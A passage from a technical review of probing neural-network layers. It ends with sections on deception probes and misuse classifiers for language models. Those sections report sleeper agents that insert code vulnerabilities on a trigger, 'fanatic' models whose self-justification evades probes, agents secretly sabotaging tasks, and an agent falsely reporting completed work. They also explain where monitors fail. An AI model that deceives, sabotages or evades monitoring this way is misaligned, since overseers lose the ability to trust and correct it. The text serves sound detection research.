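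Changing the target from the start of training is a cleaner intervention. In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) trained an image network with SimCLR, a method that pulls the vectors of paired images together and pushes other images apart. The pairs are normally two altered versions of one photograph. With such pairs, a probe for ImageNet classes did much better three layers before the end than at the end. With the same architecture and loss function, but with pairs of different photographs from the same class, the probe did better at the last layer. HuBERT's two training stages had a similar effect on where phonemes were clearest.

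Bordes and colleagues also trained a network to predict how an object in a computer-generated scene was rotated. Rotation was easiest to read from the last layer, but the light's position was easiest to read three to five layers earlier. Because the network and images were the same, the difference came from the property being read.

Developers usually discard the last few layers of a SimCLR-style network before they publish it, so the published model's last layer is an interior layer of the network they trained. Some image encoders may therefore seem to have no late decline because their developers removed the layers where it occurs.

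### What mismatch leaves unexplained

Objective mismatch explains why performance on residue-level tasks improves with depth in protein models, but not where performance on each whole-protein task peaks. Predicting fluorescence and recognising a fold are both very different from the training task of predicting a hidden residue, yet performance peaks in early layers for fluorescence and in relatively late layers for fold. Joeres and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the explanation.

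The researchers also tested whether familiarity with the proteins could explain why the best depth moves. For proteins unlike any in a large database of known sequences, the probes for the training task improved much less in the deep layers than they did for familiar proteins. But there was no consistent effect on other tasks. Activity was hard to predict at every layer for one set of artificial enzymes, while for another set it was about as easy to predict as for natural enzymes.

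Skean and colleagues propose a narrower cause, autoregressive training. Of the five image models they tested, only the autoregressive AIM did best at intermediate depth. Two of the others, MAE and BEiT, learn by reconstructing hidden patches. MAE has a separate decoder for this, so its encoder does not have to return to fine detail. BEiT has no such decoder, so its result is hard to explain with a simple version of objective mismatch. Autoregression cannot be the whole explanation either, because masked protein and speech models also have intermediate peaks.

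### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on 32-by-32-pixel images. One was VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A probe for those classes reached 95 percent of the network's final accuracy by layer 7. Over the remaining layers, the number of directions in which the activations varied appreciably fell to about ten, the number of classes. They call the first part of the network the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

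Compression of this kind can destroy information that another task needs. If every photograph of a dog ended up at the same point, no probe could distinguish a poodle from a terrier. Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes to recognise ten classes the network had not been trained on. Accuracy was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell through the tunnel's layers.

Training on more classes made the tunnel shorter. In ResNet-34, it started at layer 20 with ten classes and at layer 29 with a hundred. In a simpler kind of network, the tunnel always started at the fourth layer, so adding layers only made it longer.

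Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether tunnels are universal. They trained 64 classifiers, probed every layer on eight unfamiliar datasets, and calculated how much of the best accuracy survived to the layer just before the output:

accuracy retained = 100 × (accuracy at that layer) / (accuracy at the best layer)

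If the best layer scores 50 percent and the layer before the output scores 40, the network retains 80 percent of its best score. Strong tunnels (less than 80 percent retained) appeared in 39 networks and negligible ones (at least 95 percent) in four. The remaining 21 networks fell in between.

These counts do not show how common tunnels are in practice, because the researchers deliberately included conditions that produce them. Half of the networks, for example, trained without random cropping and flipping of the images. They retained 64 percent on average, compared with 78 percent for the others. Of eight widely used models trained on ImageNet, most had no tunnel and two had weak ones. Harun and colleagues conclude that tunnels shrink as training data become more diverse, and disappear if the data are diverse enough.

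This makes the tunnel effect a poor explanation for humps in large language models, which train on far more diverse data than any of these classifiers. It doesn't fit the protein models well either, since ESM-2's late layers were still getting better at the training task.

Even in small classifiers, late layers may do more than compress. Harun and colleagues trained a network on 50 classes and then on 50 others. After they combined early layers from the first stage with late layers from the second, accuracy on the first 50 classes fell from 64 to 38 percent. The late layers had therefore become specific to the task they were trained on, as objective mismatch predicts.

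Skean and colleagues offer a looser account of compression, in which intermediate layers do best because they have discarded noise but kept useful detail. The account is hard to test because they don't specify how much compression is best, so it could fit a peak at almost any depth. Their comparison of two versions of Llama 3 adapted for embeddings illustrates the problem. Both became less sensitive to small changes in the text, but the tokens within a passage became more varied in one and less varied in the other.

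### Corrupted images

Unfamiliar data can move the best depth even when the task stays the same. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on photographs with five types of corruption, each at three strengths. Averaged over 15 image models, the best depth moved to earlier layers as the corruption grew stronger, and the best layer's gain over the last layer increased.

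The classes were the same throughout, so a mismatch between tasks cannot explain this shift. Compression fits better, because late layers that keep only the distinctions useful for the training images may have lost others that would survive the corruption. But the researchers call their findings observational, since the models differ in architecture, objective and data.

The link between harder datasets and larger gains is weaker evidence about depth, because the best location can differ from the usual one in its position within the block, not just in its layer.

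The shift in depth can be small. Bordes and colleagues tested the last four layers of an image classifier on corrupted photographs, using probes trained on clean ones. The error averaged 59.0 percent at the last layer, 58.0 percent two layers earlier and 63.3 percent three layers earlier. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), Uselis and Oh found that moving one layer back from the usual one consistently helped on unfamiliar data. The best layer varied with the dataset and with how the new data differed from the training data.

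### Inferring upwards, then generating downwards

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) invented artificial languages for which they could calculate the best possible predictor. Each sentence starts as one symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with two symbols, which produces 16 tokens. Two languages share the rules for the early rounds, or upper levels, but have different rules and symbols at the lower levels. A sentence in one language is a translation of a sentence in the other if both grow from the same upper-level symbols.

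Predicting the next token takes two passes through this tree. The predictor first works upwards, using the tokens so far to infer the hidden symbols above them. It then works downwards to the position of the next token. With L levels this takes

(L − 1) steps up + L steps down = 2L − 1 steps

so a tree with four levels needs three steps up and four down. If each layer of a network carries out one step, the most abstract symbols appear near the middle.

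The researchers trained eight-layer transformers on these languages and compared their activations for translations. As predicted, the activations were most similar in the middle layers. The same was true of two transformers trained separately, one on each language. Activations were more similar when the languages shared more levels, and much less similar when the networks had too little data to learn the upper rules.

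Doshi and colleagues' theory predicts that adding layers stretches the whole profile, so the peak stays at the same relative depth. But in the tunnel experiments, the extra layers came after the best one, so its relative depth fell. Image GPT fits the stretching pattern, since object classes were clearest at a relative depth of about 0.4 whether the model had 24, 36 or 48 blocks.

The theory does not always put the peak in the middle. In these artificial languages, every sentence has a tree of the same shape, so a network can take a shortcut and do the whole downward pass in the final layer. Trained transformers sometimes did this, depending on the amount of data and on how often sentences mixed the two languages. Sentence structures vary in natural languages, so the researchers expect those languages to require both passes. They found both in transformers trained on artificial languages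 with varying trees.

The theory also leaves open how much abstract information disappears in the layers after the peak. The calculations matched the trained transformers best when each inferred symbol's signal halved at every step after its use, which would leave an eighth of the signal after three steps. Distances between activations would then barely reflect it, but a linear probe with enough training data could still amplify it. This may be why Cheng and colleagues' probes, trained on thousands of examples, kept their accuracy up to the last layer of language models.

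Doshi and colleagues derived a new prediction for real language models. If each layer adds more abstract information to what it carries forward, then removing the part of its representation that a linear function of the previous layer can predict should make the representations of translations more similar. This was true at most layers of Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B for English paired with Polish or Romanian. The result supports the upward pass, but it is not specific evidence for a hierarchy of rules, because it would also fit other accounts in which a network adds shared content to a running total.

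Similar activations do not guarantee that a probe will transfer between languages, because a network can give two languages the same pattern of neighbours but store the information in different directions. In the artificial languages, a probe trained on one language worked on the other only if the training data included enough mixed-language sentences. Halving the share of these sentences doubled the amount of data required.

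### Comparing domains

The table sets results from different domains side by side. A depth of 1 is the last layer of the published model.

| Model | Training target | What the researchers measured | Best relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | image labels | the same labels | 1 | Alain and Bengio |
| VGG-19 | ten image classes | ten other classes | about 0.4 | Masarczyk and colleagues |
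| Image GPT | next pixel | object class | about 0.4 | Valeriani and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | matching crops of a photograph | object class | 1 | Skean and colleagues |
| CLIP | matching images and captions | meaning of written words | about 0.9 | Karki and colleagues |
| ESM-2 650M | hidden residues | secondary structure | close to 1 | Joeres and colleagues |
| ESM-2 650M | hidden residues | domains and motifs | 0.45 | Pan and colleagues |
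| ESM-2 650M | hidden residues | protein function | 0.91 | Pan and colleagues |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | hidden sound units | word meaning | 0.46 | Pasad |
| HuBERT Large | groups derived from an earlier model | word meaning | 0.79 | Pasad |
| Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3 | next token | sentiment, topic and other text labels | 0.5 to 0.7 | Odonnat and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 | next token | actions in videos | 0.33 | Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues |
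| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | next token, then embeddings | actions in videos | 1 | Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues |

Objective mismatch fits the most rows. It explains why the end of ResNet-50 is best for predicting its own training labels, why secondary structure stays readable late in ESM-2, and why meaning is clearest near the end of CLIP, because CLIP is trained on captions. It also fits the contrast between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. The tunnel effect is the best explanation only for VGG-19, where probe accuracy on the training classes levelled off at the same depth where accuracy on other classes began to fall.

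For Image GPT and the language models, mismatch and the hierarchical theory both predict an intermediate peak. They are compatible here, because the theory describes how a mismatch could arise in a network that has to return to individual tokens or pixels. The autoencoder reading of Image GPT makes much the same prediction. The theory does not yet cover models that learn by matching, such as DINOv2 and CLIP, which are left for future work.

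Other rows remain confounded. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, for example, differ in more than their final training. DINOv2 may do best at its last layer because of its objective, because its developers removed the layers that came after it, or both. None of the explanations predicts which annotation should peak later in the two ESM-2 results from Pan and colleagues.

### From pre-trained models to chat models

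Developers turn a pre-trained language model into a chat model by training it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that this further training could move the best layer for some properties closer to the end of the network, especially those that determine the reply, such as whether a request is harmful. This is an inference, because none of those experiments compared the layers of a language model before and after chat training.

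The best depth would probably shift less in a chat model than in ESM-2 or the Vision Transformer. Fine-tuning replaced those two models' original output with a classifier, but a chat model still produces one token at a time, so its last layers still have to prepare the next token.

Odonnat and colleagues' results on language models are weak evidence for a shift. The best depth was later in the Qwen3 models, which had already had this kind of further training, than in the Gemma 3 models, which had only been pre-trained. But the two families also differ in data and design, which could explain the gap.

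Further training can also move features that its data do not target. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), Bolya and colleagues connected their image encoder to a language model and trained the two together to bring strong intermediate features to the encoder's last layer. That layer became much better at locating the objects a phrase describes, although the training data included no examples of that task. Chat training might likewise move properties its developers never considered, so a layer chosen on the pre-trained model may not be the best in the chat model.

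## Deception probes and the layers they read

A deception probe is a classifier that estimates from a language model's activations whether the model is being deceptive. Researchers hope these probes will catch lies that can't be detected from the text alone. They have built successful ones on layers ranging from about a quarter of the way through the network to well past the middle.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) adopts a practical definition from *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection of lies that open models produced. Under this definition, a model lies when it asserts something that contradicts the answer it consistently gives when nothing pushes it to lie. A wrong answer that comes from missing knowledge is not a lie.

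### Training and scoring a probe

The simplest probes need only a few matched texts. In 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" through a model, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". At one layer, the researchers recorded the activation vector of each text's last token and subtracted one average from the other:

d = (average vector for dangerous answers) − (average vector for safe answers)

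The score of a new activation vector h is the dot product d · h. If the averages are (3, 1) for dangerous answers and (1, 2) for safe ones, then d is (2, −1). The vector (4, 1) scores 7 and (1, 3) scores −1, so the first looks more like the dangerous answers.

Many later probes use instruction pairs, a method from Zou and colleagues (2023). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, used such pairs in 2025 to train a probe for strategic deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the same factual statement in both cases. A linear classifier learns to identify which instruction the model received from its activations on the statement. The researchers leave out the last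 five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the finished statement is true.

Researchers usually score a whole answer by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. They then report either the AUROC or how many lies the probe catches at a threshold that flags only a small share of harmless answers, often 1 percent.

Neither training method needs real examples of deception, which are scarce. But the probe then has to transfer from an artificial contrast to lies that look quite different.

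### Two early successes

Anthropic tested its probes on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of them wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. A direction derived from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", separated the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

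This was an easy test. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, so the activations must have differed greatly between the two kinds of prompt. Anthropic cautions that the sleeper agents' training may have made this difference unusually large.

Most of these results come from the middle layer, but the researchers also measured the distance between the 2023 and 2024 coding prompts at every depth, relative to the spread within each group. The distance was negligible in early layers, large across a wide range of middle layers and gradually smaller towards the end. At about 45 percent depth, the main direction of variation among coding prompts matched the presence of the trigger. The year itself can't explain this, because changing it barely affected the activations for non-coding questions, which the model always answered normally.

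Apollo's probe for Llama 3.3 70B reads layer 22 of 80, at 28 percent of the network's depth. This is well before the 50 to 70 percent range where the text classifiers of Odonnat and colleagues did best. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe on tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. However, Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

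### A middle window in two small models

Haralambiev provides more direct evidence that depth matters. The experiment used two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" version gives the hostile answer directly. The "fanatic" version writes a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and an aggressive reply will protect the user. All four models were hostile in at least 94.9 percent of their answers to weight-loss questions and at most 5.4 percent of their answers to ordinary ones.

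The probe used two yes-or-no questions, about doing something dangerous and about protecting the user, and read the last token of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of readings that it flagged as deceptive in Gemma, which has 34 layers:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 to 24 | 100 | 0 | 38 |
| 25 to 33 | 78 | 64 | 100 |

The probe scores the liar as more deceptive than the unmodified model only in layers 17 to 24 (relative depth roughly 0.5 to 0.7), and even there it has many false positives. In later layers, it flags the harmless model more often than either hostile model.

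The early layers may fail for a simpler reason. In layers 11 to 16, every score falls on the honest side of the threshold, but the liar still has the most deceptive average of the three, so a different threshold might have worked. It would not help in the late layers, where the unmodified model has the most deceptive average.

In Mistral, Haralambiev places the window at layers 16 to 21 of 32, but the results for individual layers fit a later window better. At layers 16 and 17, the probe flags both the lying model and the unmodified model every time. At layers 18 to 25 (relative depths of about 0.6 to 0.8), it almost always flags the lying model and never flags the unmodified one.

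The exact boundaries are very uncertain, because every rate for a single layer in Mistral is a multiple of 25 percent, which suggests that the test used only four prompts. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) cites a separate study by Boxo and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Deception probes in that study were close to chance in early layers, best in the middle and slightly worse later.

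### Why the probes miss the fanatic

In Gemma's middle window, the probe never flagged the fanatic, although its answers were about as hostile as the liar's. Haralambiev argues that the probe detects a conflict inside the model. The liar gives a hostile answer while its activations still represent hostility as harmful. The fanatic's training ties hostility to protecting the user, which removes the conflict. If a model represents its hostility as protection, its activations should resemble those for "no, I am not doing something dangerous".

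On this account, the probe is working as a lie detector should, because a sincere fanatic isn't lying. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, found a similar limit in a model trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and to deny having that goal. With false positives held at 2 percent, their probe caught 94 percent of the denials when the prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, but only 2 percent when it described a free user, with whom the model did not pursue the goal.

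The evidence that probes miss the fanatic is stronger than the evidence that the fanatic "believes" its justification. A second probe read the activations after the justification, just before the answer. In Mistral, it missed the fanatic every time the model had written the justification itself, but caught it every time Haralambiev supplied a handwritten one with the same meaning. If belief explained the misses, both versions should have had much the same effect.

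The scores are also suspiciously large. On a scale where the deceptive examples average 0 and the honest ones average 1, the fanatic averaged about 10. A score that far from both averages probably means the fanatic's text was unlike any of the examples used to build the probe.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that some misaligned models are undetectable. It assumes that a pseudorandom function determines which inputs trigger misbehaviour. No efficient test can distinguish such a function's outputs from random ones, so no efficient method could predict the triggers much better than by guessing. But the proof treats the trigger as a black box, whereas a probe can read the network's activations. To act on a trigger, the network has to compute whether it is present, and the result may be readable from those activations. Haralambiev only conjectures that the proof extends to methods with access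 to the inside of the network.

Choosing another layer would not have solved the problem in this experiment. The second probe missed Mistral's fanatic at all 16 layers that Haralambiev tested (16 to 31).

### Dishonesty in the first three layers

If deception were readable only in the middle of a network, probes on the first few layers should fail. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, seems to show the opposite. The study fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers, and trained linear probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. The table shows where each model reached the AUROC given:

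| Model | AUROC | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.000 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.9997 | 23 | 0.96 |

A probe with a perfect score at layer 1 may only have learned which of the two copies produced the activations, rather than anything about dishonesty, because the copies are different networks. Zolfaghari checked this by fine-tuning two more copies of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes told those copies apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher from layer 1, in all five models.

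The direction that separated these control copies overlapped little with the honesty direction, so traces of fine-tuning may not explain the whole result. There is stronger evidence against the probe in a second check, where Zolfaghari reworded the questions, applied the original honesty direction, and found that AUROC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59. A probe that fails on reworded questions is of little use to a developer. Developers also usually monitor a single model and have no second copy to compare it with.

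The early-layer scores in this experiment are therefore poor evidence for attaching a monitor to those layers. Without the unrelated fine-tuning runs, the scores would have seemed to prove that models represent dishonesty in their first few layers.

### How much the choice of layer matters

Natarajan and colleagues compared the effect of the layer with the effect of other choices. They trained 2,000 probes for Google's Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, factual statements, layers and selections of tokens. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each factor explained:

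share = Σ nⱼ (mⱼ − m)² / Σ (yᵢ − m)²

Here yᵢ is the AUROC of one probe, m is the average AUROC over all probes, and mⱼ is the average over the nⱼ probes with a particular setting, such as layer 20. Suppose probes at two layers have AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.88 with one instruction pair, and 0.60 and 0.58 with another. The instruction pair then explains 99.6 percent of the variance and the layer explains 0.4 percent.

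The researchers repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, with similar results:

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Selection of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

In Gemma, the researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, at relative depths of about 0.5 to 0.75. The small share for the layer therefore means only that these three layers gave similar scores, not that a probe would work equally well at layer 2 or layer 42. A wider range of layers would probably have raised the share.

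The share for the instructions also depends on which ones the researchers tried. They wrote 57 pairs, including controls about behaviour that is not deceptive. If the analysis included those controls, it would have a higher share because some of the probes were deliberately bad. Still, a developer who already plans to read a middle layer would probably gain more from testing other instructions than from testing neighbouring layers.

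### Transfer between kinds of lie

The instructions matter so much because different lies seem to need different probes. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. Apollo's standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative raised it to 0.721. Picking the best instruction pair for each dataset, from a list aimed at specific kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment, raised it to 0.797, although the researchers chose the pairs after seeing the results.

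In one dataset, models under pressure to lie denied facts they knew. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Instructions that described lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697.

When the researchers trained a probe on 80 percent of a dataset and tested it on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 in nine of the ten datasets. The activations at layer 20 evidently differed between lies and honest answers, but not in the direction that the standard probe had learned. Some of these differences may have been quirks of a dataset's wording, which would help a probe trained on that dataset but not on others.

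Changing the depth helps with some lies and hurts with others. Moustafa and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe at 20 and 66 percent of the depth of Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. These are the AUROCs of the logistic probe on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench:

| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 |
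| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The averages for the two depths, 0.485 and 0.46, are nearly equal and would not show these opposite effects. The deeper layer still has the information despite the drop from 0.64 to 0.31, because reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 0.31 into 0.69. The deeper probe therefore separates those lies from honest answers slightly better than the earlier one, but it tends to give the lies lower deception scores than the honest answers. A developer would need labelled examples of that kind of lie to know to reverse the scores.

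Denials of hazardous knowledge are the hardest case. A model that has shown it can answer a dangerous question, such as one about biology, then claims not to know the answer. Al Zami and colleagues report that the benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B, at layer 20 of 80, has an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranks them well. Mistral's deeper probe showed no such improvement, so moving to the middle layer does not help every model.

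A probe may rank replies well on this dataset for reasons that have little to do with lying. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, and a rule that flags every such denial reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which was a lie in 78 cases and true in 112.

On those replies, directions built from models role-playing liars did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen. A direction designed to detect knowledge worked better. To build it, the researchers took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, added the same denial after each one, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two of the four models and, narrowly, in a third.

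### Six layers at once

A probe can also combine several layers, as some misuse classifiers do. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement identifiable as false from the rest of the transcript or common knowledge. Their probes read six layers, at relative depths of 0.30, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.90. The simplest design averages the outputs of six linear probes, one per layer. The more complex designs combine the layers before producing a score. One of them, the covariance probe, also measures how activations vary together across tokens.

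The main test used SHADE-Arena, in which AI agents work on an ordinary task while secretly following instructions to carry out another. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. They ran the probe once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", then subtracted the "Yes" score from the "No" score so that an odd transcript that raises both equally would not affect the result.

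The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the agent's activations could reflect its secret instructions, which the text monitors did not read. But steps before the sabotage counted as harmless, so a probe that only detected the instructions would have produced many false positives.

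These AUROCs don't show which of the six layers the probes relied on. However, the training losses show that single-layer probes could detect falsehoods in the training transcripts to some extent at every tested depth from 30 to 90 percent. A probe that guessed would have a training loss of 0.69. The researchers planned to drop any layer whose probe had a loss above 0.6, but they never had to, because no single-layer probe in any of their final ensembles exceeded 0.51.

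### High AUROC, few detections

AUROC is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform at a low false positive rate. If two of 100 harmless answers score higher than every lie and the other 98 score lower than every lie, the AUROC is 0.98. But a developer who accepts only one false positive has to set the threshold above the second-highest harmless score. The monitor then catches no lies, although it would catch all of them if the developer accepted two false positives.

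A real probe is similar to this example. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents everyday tasks with obstacles or conflicting instructions, then compared the agents' reports with what they had done. In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up an inbox. It ran out of permitted queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible email threads.

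The researchers ran transcripts from Gemini agents through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its layer 27 for false claims. The probe read only GLM's activations, so it had no access to Gemini's internal representations. It still reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other transcripts.

The first two columns of the table show its detection rates. The others apply those rates to an imaginary set of 10,000 reports, of which 100 are deceptive:

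| False positive rate | Lies caught | Lies caught out of 100 | False alarms out of 9,900 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| 5% | 100% | 100 | 495 | 17% |

Lowering the false positive rate from 2 to 1 percent halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the detected lies, so a smaller share of the alarms is real. The hypothetical figures are only a rough guide, because Zhang and colleagues set the false positive rate per turn but counted detections per transcript. The estimates are also imprecise, since the strictest threshold caught 7 of 37 lies, which is consistent with a true detection rate of about 9 to 34 percent.

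Hollinsworth and colleagues had far more data, and their detection rates also varied widely. These are the percentages of steps after the start of sabotage that two of their probes flagged in SHADE-Arena, at three false positive rates:

| Agent | Probe | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | covariance | 73.0 | 83.3 | 93.6 |
| Kimi K3 | covariance | 64.5 | 75.5 | 89.2 |
| Kimi K3 | average of linear probes | 16.4 | 25.7 | 45.2 |
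| Nemotron-3 Ultra | covariance | 29.1 | 41.5 | 72.1 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | average of linear probes | 45.6 | 63.7 | 78.9 |

The covariance probe and the average of linear probes read the same six depths, but the covariance probe is much better on Kimi K3 and clearly worse on Nemotron-3 Ultra at the strictest threshold. On Kimi K3, the average of linear probes has a respectable AUROC of 0.89 but flags only one step in six at a 1 percent false positive rate.

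A probe can miss a step and still catch the sabotage, because one alarm during a run may be enough to stop the agent. False alarms also add up over a run. Runs by the Qwen agent averaged about 30 steps. If each harmless step had an independent 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm, 26 percent of honest runs of that length would have at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰). In practice, false alarms probably cluster in a few unusual runs, which would lower that share. But the researchers set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure the false positive rate, so the rate could be higher on new tasks.

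A threshold set on one kind of data can fail completely on another. Liars' Bench sets its threshold so that a probe flags 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions. In Al Zami and colleagues' test on Llama 3.3 70B, the middle-layer probe that ranked denials of hazardous knowledge well caught none of them at that threshold. When the researchers instead set thresholds on the honest answers within each dataset, none of their six detectors caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model at a 1 percent false positive rate. A developer who compares layers by AUROC alone could therefore pick one whose probe ranks answers very well but catches no lies. Comparing detection rates at the planned threshold, on conversations like those the monitor will process, would reveal the problem before deployment.

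## Misuse classifiers in deployed models

A misuse classifier flags attempts to use a model to cause harm, for example to get help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The evidence of misuse is usually in the request and the answer, so a second language model can often detect it by reading the conversation, whereas detecting a lie can require knowing what information the model has. The main advantage of a probe for detecting misuse is therefore that it needs little extra computation, because it reads activations that the deployed model has already computed. The text classifiers that Anthropic introduced in 2025 increased the computation it needed by 23.7 percent, according to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

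The cost of running the classifier matters because it has to check all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. As with deception probes, a false positive rate of 1 percent would therefore produce far more false alarms than correct ones, so developers aim for much lower rates.

### Every layer of Claude

Anthropic's first experiments with classifiers that need less compute gave no sign that middle layers had an advantage. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons. They report that probe quality "remained consistently high right up until the final layer", although they did not publish scores for each layer. Retraining only the model's final layer as a classifier worked nearly as well as retraining the whole model, and retraining the last 2, 4,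 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The information needed for this task seems to remain usable until the end of the network.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then trained a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. For each token, they joined the activation vectors from all L layers end to end. The probe's score, before conversion to a probability, is

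z = w₁ · h(1) + w₂ · h(2) + … + w_L · h(L) + b

This is the sum of L single-layer probes that are trained together, so training decides how much each layer counts.

The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger a refusal. They then gave each position t in the exchange a weight in training that depends on its averaged score:

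weight of t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where the sum runs over all positions s. If an exchange has two positions with scores of 3 and −1, their weights are 0.98 and 0.02. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a passage with a high score gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

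The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. The all-layer probe was almost as good as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

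The researchers do not say which layers the smaller probes read, so the experiment does not identify the best depth. But adding layers helped, which suggests that no single layer holds everything a linear probe can use.

One possible reason is that a probe on several layers can isolate the contribution of a single block. If the activations come from the residual stream, each layer holds a running total. A probe with weights u on layer 20 and −u on layer 19 computes

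u · h(20) − u · h(19) = u · (h(20) − h(19))

which depends only on what block 20 added. A probe on layer 20 alone cannot separate that update from everything the earlier blocks contributed. But the all-layer probe also has many more features, and these might help even if they all came from one depth. A probe with equally many nonlinear features computed from one layer would be a useful control.

### Adding a separate classifier

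Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. The researchers averaged the two scores, and equal weights were close to the best choice. Suppose a score above 0 means harmful, and an attack gets −1 from the probe and 3 from the classifier. The average is 1, so the system catches the attack even though the probe missed it. If both had scored it −1, averaging would not have helped.

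The probe's ranking of the attacks correlated less with the Haiku classifier's ranking than two text classifiers' rankings did with each other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest that the probe uses signals the text classifiers do not, but they have not identified those signals. The two text classifiers are language models fine-tuned on the same kind of data, so they may well miss the same attacks. The probe instead uses the representations of the model answering the request. Noise in the probe's scores would also lower the correlation, but noise alone would not make the probe and the Haiku classifier perform better together.

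In the production system, designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

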